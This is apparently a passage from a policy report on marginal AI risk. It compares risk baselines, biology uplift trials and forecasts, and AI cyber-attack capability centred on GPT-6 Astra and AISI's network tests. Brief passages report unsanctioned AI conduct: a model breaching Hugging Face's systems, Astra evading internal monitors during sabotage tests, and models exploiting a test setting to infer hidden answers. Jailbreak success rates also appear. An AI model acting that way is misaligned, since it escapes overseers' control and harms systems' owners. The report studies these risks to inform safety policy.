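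One good reply is that at least some developers never justified their work by how little harm it adds. They think they make the world safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he expected the overall risk from AI to be lower with Anthropic than without it, because other companies could adopt the safety methods it published and would copy its responsible practices to compete for staff. If he is right, Anthropic's marginal risk is negative, and asking it to leave the field would be a mistake.

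That claim is much harder to check than a claim about one model, because it requires guessing how the whole industry would have developed without Anthropic. Several companies could also sincerely believe the same thing about themselves, and they could not all be right if their competition was what made AI dangerous. Amodei acknowledges part of this difficulty, writing that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. In the same essay, he calls for legislation to control how fast the most capable models advance, rather than relying on example alone.

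### Open-weight models and the rising baseline

If a developer withdraws a closed model or strengthens its safeguards, the post-AI baseline may fall. But developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so whatever it lets people do stays in the baseline permanently.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, as in the example of the twenty releases. It says open-weight developers in particular should not decide whether to release a model by comparing it with their previous release, a practice it calls a "slippery slope".

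Suppose an open-weight developer tries to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data. The model scores 80% on a hacking test. It would have scored 90% with the material left in, and its predecessor scored 30%.

The new model scores 10 points lower on hacking than the model the developer could have released, but 50 points higher than its predecessor. Both comparisons are accurate, so the company and its critics could each cite the one that supports their position. The release also raises the baseline for later models. If another open-weight model then scores 85%, its developer can describe the increase as a minor 5 points, although the score is 55 points above the best one before the first release.

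Removing the material can still help by keeping the baseline lower, provided no open model is already as capable. When such a model exists, a developer that looks only at its own marginal effect has little reason to remove anything.

Developers of closed models face the reverse temptation, to relax their own protections because an open model is already available. Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as allowing this comparison for security measures, but leaving unclear whether it is allowed for other safeguards. The comparison makes some sense for security, since a thief gains less from stealing a model if a similar one is free to download. It makes less sense for safeguards against misuse, because some attackers may lack the computing power or skill to run a large open model themselves, and a closed model's refusal may still hinder them.

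### Which baseline answers which question

Marginal assessment remains useful for some purposes despite these objections, in part because catastrophes are too rare for analysts to estimate absolute risk with much confidence. Comparing the risk with and without a model can avoid the need for some of the numbers that analysts lack. If nobody knows whether there are 10 potential attackers or 10,000, estimates of the total harm may differ by a factor of 1,000. In either case, a model that doubles every attacker's chance of success doubles the expected harm, and researchers may be able to measure that doubling in a trial.

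Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, describe a similar problem for ordinary organizations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. These organizations often lack the correct answers needed to score either one, because outcomes arrive late, are too expensive to establish or cannot be known. People may also have treated the old process as safe only by convention. Comparing the two directly is then more practical than calculating the absolute risk of each. But the comparison only shows whether the new system is better or worse than the old one, so if the old process was dangerous, an equally dangerous replacement would pass.

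The other defence is that useless safeguards can do harm. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one in every 100 legitimate questions about biology. If people ask a million such questions a month, it blocks 10,000 questions from students, doctors and researchers. If every attacker could get the same help from another model, the filter would prevent no harm. A company needs a post-AI baseline to discover this. With a pre-AI baseline, it would learn only that the unfiltered model was more dangerous than a search engine in 2021, which would not help it decide whether to use the filter.

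The dispute becomes easier to settle once people specify what they want to know.

| Question | What to compare with |
|---|---|
| Would withholding this model, or guarding it more strictly, prevent harm now? | The models and tools that people could use instead today (a post-AI baseline) |
| How much has AI as a whole raised the risk? | A fixed point before modern AI (a pre-AI baseline) |
| Is a developer's newest model more dangerous than its last one? | The developer's own previous model |
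| What would a joint limit on all developers achieve? | A world in which they all keep to the limit |
| Is the total risk tolerable? | An agreed limit on absolute risk |

The fixed baseline has to be chosen carefully because the measured increase depends on it. In the example of the twenty releases, an analyst who chose a year in which five had already happened would report a rise of 108% instead of 165%. Companies do use different baselines in practice. OpenAI refers to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023, which already included GPT-4. A fixed baseline also gets harder to reproduce as AI spreads into search engines and other everyday software, because researchers have to find or recreate tools that most people no longer use.

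A comparison with a pre-AI baseline might show that risk has risen by 165%, but people would still have to decide whether that was too much, given the starting level and the benefits of AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than each company. AI developers apply their own thresholds, usually to one risk at a time, and their frameworks often don't explain how to combine those risks into a judgement about overall risk.

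## Is knowledge what stops attackers? Evidence from biology

Biology is where researchers have tried hardest to measure what AI adds, and where the positions in this debate first disagree on a question of fact. Giving novices a chatbot should barely change what they can complete if Ouagrham-Gormley is right that would-be attackers mainly lack practical skill and organization, but it could change a good deal if Amodei and Götting are right.

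In studies so far, how much AI helps novices depends heavily on the task. It now helps them considerably with difficult biology questions, but in the only large laboratory trial, which used mid-2025 models, it made no measurable difference to how many novices finished the work.

### How an uplift trial works

Most uplift trials compare people who have AI with a control group that has only the internet. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more determined, and the researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the model. In the better trials, scorers don't know which group produced the work, and the researchers register their main outcome in advance so that they can't pick a more striking one later.

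Nearly all these trials give the control group no AI, so they can't show how much more a new model helps than last year's model did.

Researchers also have to choose what to score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a model usually answers alone, so it measures what the model knows but not whether a person could get that knowledge from it and use it. In a planning study, people write a plan for a project, and specialists grade it. A good plan scores well even if its writer could never carry it out. In a laboratory trial, participants handle real equipment, and assessors examine what they produce. This is much closer to real work, although somebody else has stocked the laboratory and nobody asks the participants to make anything dangerous.

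### Plans on paper

The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024, which found no significant advantage over the internet, were both planning studies. RAND's participants used public versions of two models and ran into refusals. People with one model scored slightly below the internet group, and people with the other scored slightly above it. OpenAI gave its participants a research version that refused less. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, biologists with PhDs gained 0.88 points from the model and students, who knew less, gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

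By 2025 the results looked different. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people who planned with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stronger safeguards. But such trials were tiny. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 to 10 participants as an example of the size of earlier uplift studies, and one unusually able person can shift the average of such a small group a lot. A higher score also doesn't mean a plan would work. In a trial of an earlier Claude model, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

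Anthropic has since run written trials with specialists. On a virology task, biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 33-person trial reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% without it, a statistically significant difference. The graders considered none of the participants' plans fully workable.

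These results suggest that a chatbot can help experts even though they can already read the literature, since the control group could read it too and did much worse. But scores are a poor guide to danger when no plan in either group would work, because the average can rise from 37% to 64% without producing a workable plan. How much the improvement matters depends on whether a specialist could find and fix the remaining mistakes in the lab, which a written trial can't test.

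### Questions on a screen

In their own study, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each typically did a single computing task, either with or without AI. People with AI could use several leading models of the time and compare their answers.

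In the paper, novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those without it (just over 17% compared with about 5%), though they were still wrong more than four times out of five. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups, which makes the difference look larger than it was. The effect is still large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect.

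The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the eight benchmarks, has particularly influenced the argument about tacit knowledge. SecureBio built it from 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question describes a situation and offers four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. The 36 expert virologists SecureBio tested averaged 22.1%. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts, even on questions chosen from their own specialties.

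Novices in the trial scored 5.1% on this test with the internet and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' average. The comparison with experts is not quite fair, since they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On another test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. So the novices got only part of the help available, and might get more as they learn to use the tools or the tools become easier to use.

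AI gave no advantage on one benchmark, a long virology problem on which the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given both groups the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of AI's usual help with such a problem comes from finding and selecting the right source, as Götting argued. The evidence for that is thin, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

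A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test shows that some knowledge that people called tacit is now within reach. Models can often supply things that experts learned by experience and that no textbook stated clearly. But somebody had to put each question and its answer into words, so the test can't cover skills that nobody can describe, such as the feel of handling a delicate sample.

Newer models score higher still. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's results on four tests of the practical knowledge a novice would need. OpenAI compares each score with a threshold based on how well experts did. The model refused some questions, so OpenAI calculated the scores twice.

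| Test | Line based on experts | Astra, with refusals counted as wrong | Astra, with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The third row shows how much refusals can affect a result. Astra answered 38 of the test's 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so whether it passed the experts' line depends entirely on how those 16 are counted. OpenAI counts them as correct because it wants an upper limit on what the model knows, and someone might get past the refusals. SecureBio, which also tested Astra before its release, excludes refused questions. On that basis, it measured 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score it had seen. Differences between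 models' scores in different reports may therefore reflect how refusals were counted.

Astra scored below the expert baseline on published protocols but above it on unpublished ones. We would expect the opposite from a system that only repeats what it has read. Different experts set the two baselines, and the tests may differ in difficulty, so the result is only a hint that Astra does more than that. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High in biology as a precaution. It is also considering retiring two of the four tests because models may be near the highest scores those tests can usefully measure.

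### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether LLMs help novices get further in practice, which benchmarks could not settle. The team, mainly from Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. The trial had 153 participants, while earlier hands-on studies had been pilots with ten or fewer.

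None of the participants had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from fields related to biology. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and worked alone on five tasks that together represented the stages of producing a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Assessors scored the samples without knowing who had made them.

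Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal.

So few people finished that the trial gave little information about the size of any effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the control group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

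The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true effect is probably somewhere between cutting the chance of success by about a quarter and multiplying it by just over two and a half. They estimated the chance of any benefit at about 86%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it does make a very large effect from the AI models tested unlikely.

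Small gains could still multiply over several tasks, as in the earlier three-barrier example. If AI made success at each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, it would make success at the whole sequence 2.9 times as likely. The researchers estimated that AI made success at the core sequence only 1.32 times as likely, perhaps partly because the same capable people tend to succeed at each task.

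AI did help people get started and get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On the easiest core task, keeping cells alive and growing, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner. People who were further along when the trial ended might have finished with more time, so the final success rate may understate how much AI helped.

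Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Those who used the models most did no better on the cell task than those who used them least.

The trial comes close to the test proposed earlier for a new kind of threat, which was to name a limit that people rely on and see whether AI removes it. Here the limit is that untrained people can't do the work. In mid-2025, AI did not remove it for about 95% of the novices who had access. In the control group, about one novice in 15 completed the core tasks with only the internet and a well-stocked laboratory, so the limit was not absolute even without AI, at least for simplified tasks like these.

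### Knowledge or skill?

A later study of the same trial found that, in many cases, participants advised by a model failed for a reason other than a lack of hands-on skill. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND published the study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), in November after reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks.

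They concentrated on the second core task. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis indicated that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Since only 12 then succeeded, nearly all the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many people had requested both right and wrong options, and the notebooks showed that many of them went on to use the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked.

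This changes the explanation for why 65 people in the AI group did not complete the task. Seventeen never requested materials. Thirty-one used the wrong materials or the wrong method, often after getting bad advice from the models. The other 17 made the right choices and still failed. Of the 29 people with a sound plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 people who began had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled at the bench. Even so, a lack of correct knowledge seems to have stopped at least as many people as a lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift, because they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

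This weakens the trial as evidence for Ouagrham-Gormley's view, though it supports one of her points. She had warned that AI advice can contain errors that only an expert would notice, and these novices often missed them. But that barrier will disappear if improved models stop making such errors. The other 17 people fit her account better, since more than half of those with a workable plan could not carry it out.

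Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one. Learning to follow a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks or months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but think that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience in general to keep people safe.

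The cell task supports Jia and colleagues. Experts had expected it to be hard because it depends on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the control group taught themselves. The low success rate across all three tasks supports the sceptics, since most people who can learn one skill in two months still can't learn all the skills that a longer project requires. Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, which exists to reduce biological risks, and they base their conclusion mostly on their own laboratory experience. They also say less about the difficulties of teams and organizations, which were central to the Soviet example.

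### From uplift to the chance of an epidemic

Estimating risk takes more than a trial result. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that chance.

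The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% in a scenario where AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% in one where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' estimate for the influenza scenario fell to 0.4% when they assumed two sets of safeguards. Developers would keep the most capable models closed and protect them against attempts to get round their restrictions, and the law would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together these removed about nine-tenths of the risk that the experts estimated AI had added. That reduction is the experts' judgement and is not based on an experiment. The trial by Zhang and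 colleagues gives some reason to doubt the safeguards inside the models, because about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. The trial used 2025 models, and safeguards have changed since. For example, Anthropic now sends biology requests that its filters flag in Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model.

Most of the experts expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute checked this with SecureBio and found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5% a year.

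A later survey gave a lower estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the laboratory trial and the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median forecast for the outbreak was 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions, which may explain some of the gap. People who imagine a model beating the top virologists may also imagine a world that is more dangerous in other ways, then lower their estimate when a model does it and little else has changed. Either way, estimates of what the risk will be if AI gains a certain ability deserve some caution.

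The forecasters also misjudged the trial. Their median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Both mistakes are consistent with a wide gap between knowing about biology and being able to do laboratory work.

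When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates in case a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original figure, even though five times as many novices could do the work with AI. The forecasters evidently believed that other things hold attackers back too. Their definition also included accidental outbreaks, which have little to do with what a novice can learn from a chatbot.

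The individual forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The change in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% is very small by comparison.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also connects ability with harm, using an explicit model that combines historical cases with expert judgement. In one scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the average were 100,000, the same rise in probability would add 850 expected deaths a year. The assumption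 about severity therefore matters at least as much as the measured uplift, and uplift trials can't measure severity.

All these estimates concern known kinds of biological harm that become more likely because more people can cause them. By the median expert's figures, this existing threat could grow fivefold.

### What the trials can't detect

The laboratory trial is now more than a year old, and the models in it are several generations behind. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems and helped with the study, notes that companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. A company usually plans to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so it can't wait for a trial that lasts months. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. It adds that this approach works only if a company can still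 tighten the safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Money is not the main obstacle. The original trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR estimates for one leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. Forecasters in the later survey expected a success rate of only 7% in such a repeat, but they predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the original trial's failures began with bad advice.

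Trials can underestimate or overestimate what a real attacker could do. The participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work, and were not allowed to study at home. A determined person could spend far longer. But the participants also had safety training, a full set of equipment and no need to hide, and they did not have to find the materials or join the separate tasks into a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

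Averages can also hide the people who matter most. If AI enabled one novice in 1,000 to complete a dangerous project, that would be a serious change across a large population. But a trial with 77 people in the AI group would have only about a 7% chance of including such a person, and would probably show no uplift.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns experts. AI clearly helped them in written trials, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of what it adds for people who already have the skills. These people may gain the most from AI, because they are the most likely to have only one barrier left. Experts also appear in the limited evidence about real use. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which it had blocked worrying biological work with Claude. The users were scientists, not the novices whom most trials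 study, though five cases that one company chose to publish are weak evidence of how common such use is.

METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and research on new designs has no agreed measure of success. The lack of an agreed measure affects almost every test in this field. Graders need to know the right answer before they can score a response, so most trials and benchmarks cover procedures that specialists mastered long ago. These tests can detect wider access to an old capability, but not an unprecedented threat.

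OpenAI's newest tests try to get around this by using experiments with unpublished results. The company now has four tests for the Critical level in biology, at which a model would help an expert develop a dangerous new threat. They measure whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments that are less dangerous than the work of real concern. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On a test of how changes to a human protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.30.

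These tests are the closest thing to public evidence on whether AI creates a new kind of threat in biology, and so far they suggest it does not. They are also new and rather uncertain. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary, and based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It is retiring an older test partly because some versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test software to work out a fact that was meant to be hidden from them. Even passing all four tests would show only that a model can predict the results of experiments on stand-ins.

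## Has AI created a new kind of cyber threat?

In computer security, unlike in biology, a developer has announced that one of its models reached the threshold for a new kind of threat. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level on 1 September 2026, and British government testers supported that rating three months later. Yet the AI-assisted attacks that British officials described in November still exploited old weaknesses. AI seems to have gained the ability to mount a new kind of attack before any such attacks occurred. People who accept these facts can still disagree about whether software is a "new" threat if it does cheaply what a few skilled people could already do.

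### From assistant to attacker

In 2025 researchers such as Guo and colleagues still assessed AI mainly as an aid to attacks that people already knew how to carry out. This was reasonable at the time, since OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or computer security.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level for models that significantly increase existing risks. In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview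 was the first model to complete the attack, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level challenges; before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

The network was small and weakly defended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

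Some of these limits disappeared quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation in three of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a company could build a model capable of hacking without intending to.

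### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions. Separately, it paused some training for two weeks after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also describes the breach.

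By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

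This is strong evidence that Astra can find and use zero-day vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence that it meets the rest of the definition, which requires a model to do so in *many* hardened critical systems without human intervention. The examples OpenAI gave involve browsers and an operating system, and its staff had to judge how far the ability extends to other systems, such as the software that runs a factory.

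Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". If "hardened" means that top class, Astra had arguably not reached the threshold in September.

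### What the framework promised

OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's response looks more like a slowdown. The company continued work on Astra that met the new security requirements, as well as smaller training runs. The largest planned run was on hold until 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" as its framework required, although the framework required a halt.

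OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The halt was meant to last only until the company had specified its safeguards, and it could say that the new requirements were those safeguards. It also had not confirmed that Astra was Critical when it let some of the work continue. The delay had real drawbacks too. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work, and in mid-August a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

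The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI decided for itself what would be adequate while parts of the project were still running. A halt can be very short if it ends as soon as the developer is satisfied with its own new rules. Still, the Critical level served its main purpose, which was to change what the company did before any customer had the model.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked more advanced work such as creating attacks. OpenAI first gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to follow with a programme for trusted defenders.

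Astra itself refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors of its behaviour when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

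### The test of 1 December

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, which contained a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in and followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures.

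| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

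The models succeeded after being given only a goal. AISI reported that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in any of its earlier networks. This is much closer to research than to following instructions from a library.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with Astra. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had disabled one standard protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI thinks a larger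 budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is also less conclusive than it sounds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve about one time in 20. More importantly, all 23 successes were against the same network, with the same configuration mistake. They show that the Astra models can reliably break into Zero Energy, but are much weaker evidence of what fraction of real companies the models could break into. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most real companies use. It also lacked the old, neglected systems that many companies have, which would probably make an attacker's job easier.

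The lack of human defenders is perhaps the most important caveat, but real defenders can miss a lot. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) describes tests in which specialists from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, broke deep into two organizations that run essential services. Only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

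### A step or a slope

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor succeeded every time, but a test that counts only complete break-ins can make gradual progress look like a sudden change of kind. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has the same independent chance of getting through each one. Raising that chance from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of completing the whole attack from about 3% to about 73%, so a modest improvement on single steps would turn an almost useless tool into a dangerous one.

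Both would be right, but the owner of a network mainly cares about the whole attack. So an important change can happen quickly even without a sudden advance in the technology.

AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the projections. This evidence fits rapid, accelerating improvement at least as well as it fits a single sudden jump.

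When capability increases gradually, it would be hard for anyone to tell at the time that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had full access to Astra and its own definition to apply, but it still took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer. AISI published its supporting evidence almost three months after the public release.

### Did people already do this?

One view is that AI has changed the cost, scale and autonomy of attacks, but that the threat itself is old. Skilled criminals, researchers and intelligence agencies were finding zero-day vulnerabilities long before language models could write code. People have also broken into well-protected networks, as the CISA specialists did. A good human team could achieve every outcome in the Zero Energy test.

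The opposing argument is that finding an unknown flaw goes beyond using existing knowledge. The sceptics' comparison with a library fails more clearly here than in biology. No library held the two flaws that Astra found during OpenAI's test, because nobody had reported them. A company cannot defend releasing such a model by showing that its answers were already online.

This argument is correct that the knowledge is new, but it is weaker evidence that the threat is of a new kind. People have been discovering unknown flaws for a long time, and most new ones call for the same response as earlier ones: somebody writes a patch and everybody installs it. Another zero-day is therefore not a new kind of threat if that means a threat unlike any that defenders have seen before.

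AI might create a new kind of threat if it finds enough previously unknown software flaws, because the scarcity of such flaws has protected people. An attacker who has one valuable flaw will usually save it for a valuable target, since using it may reveal it. Most organizations have been able to ignore this kind of attack because nobody would waste such a flaw on them.

Suppose a team of specialists charges $20,000 (an invented figure) to attempt a break-in. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, the same money would pay for about 119 attempts. It would then make sense to attack organizations that were never worth the specialists' time. But the $168 covers only the use of the model. An attacker would also need a version without safeguards, which OpenAI does not offer to the public.

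This report proposed earlier that AI creates a new kind of threat when it removes a limit that people were relying on. Here, the limit is the small number of people who can find unknown flaws and break into well-defended systems. That limit was gone in AISI's test, which had no safeguards and nobody defending the network. This seems a better reason to call the capability new than any argument about whether a zero-day counts as new knowledge. It also means that the change is in who can attack and at what scale, and hardly at all in the harm.

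### Discovery against repair

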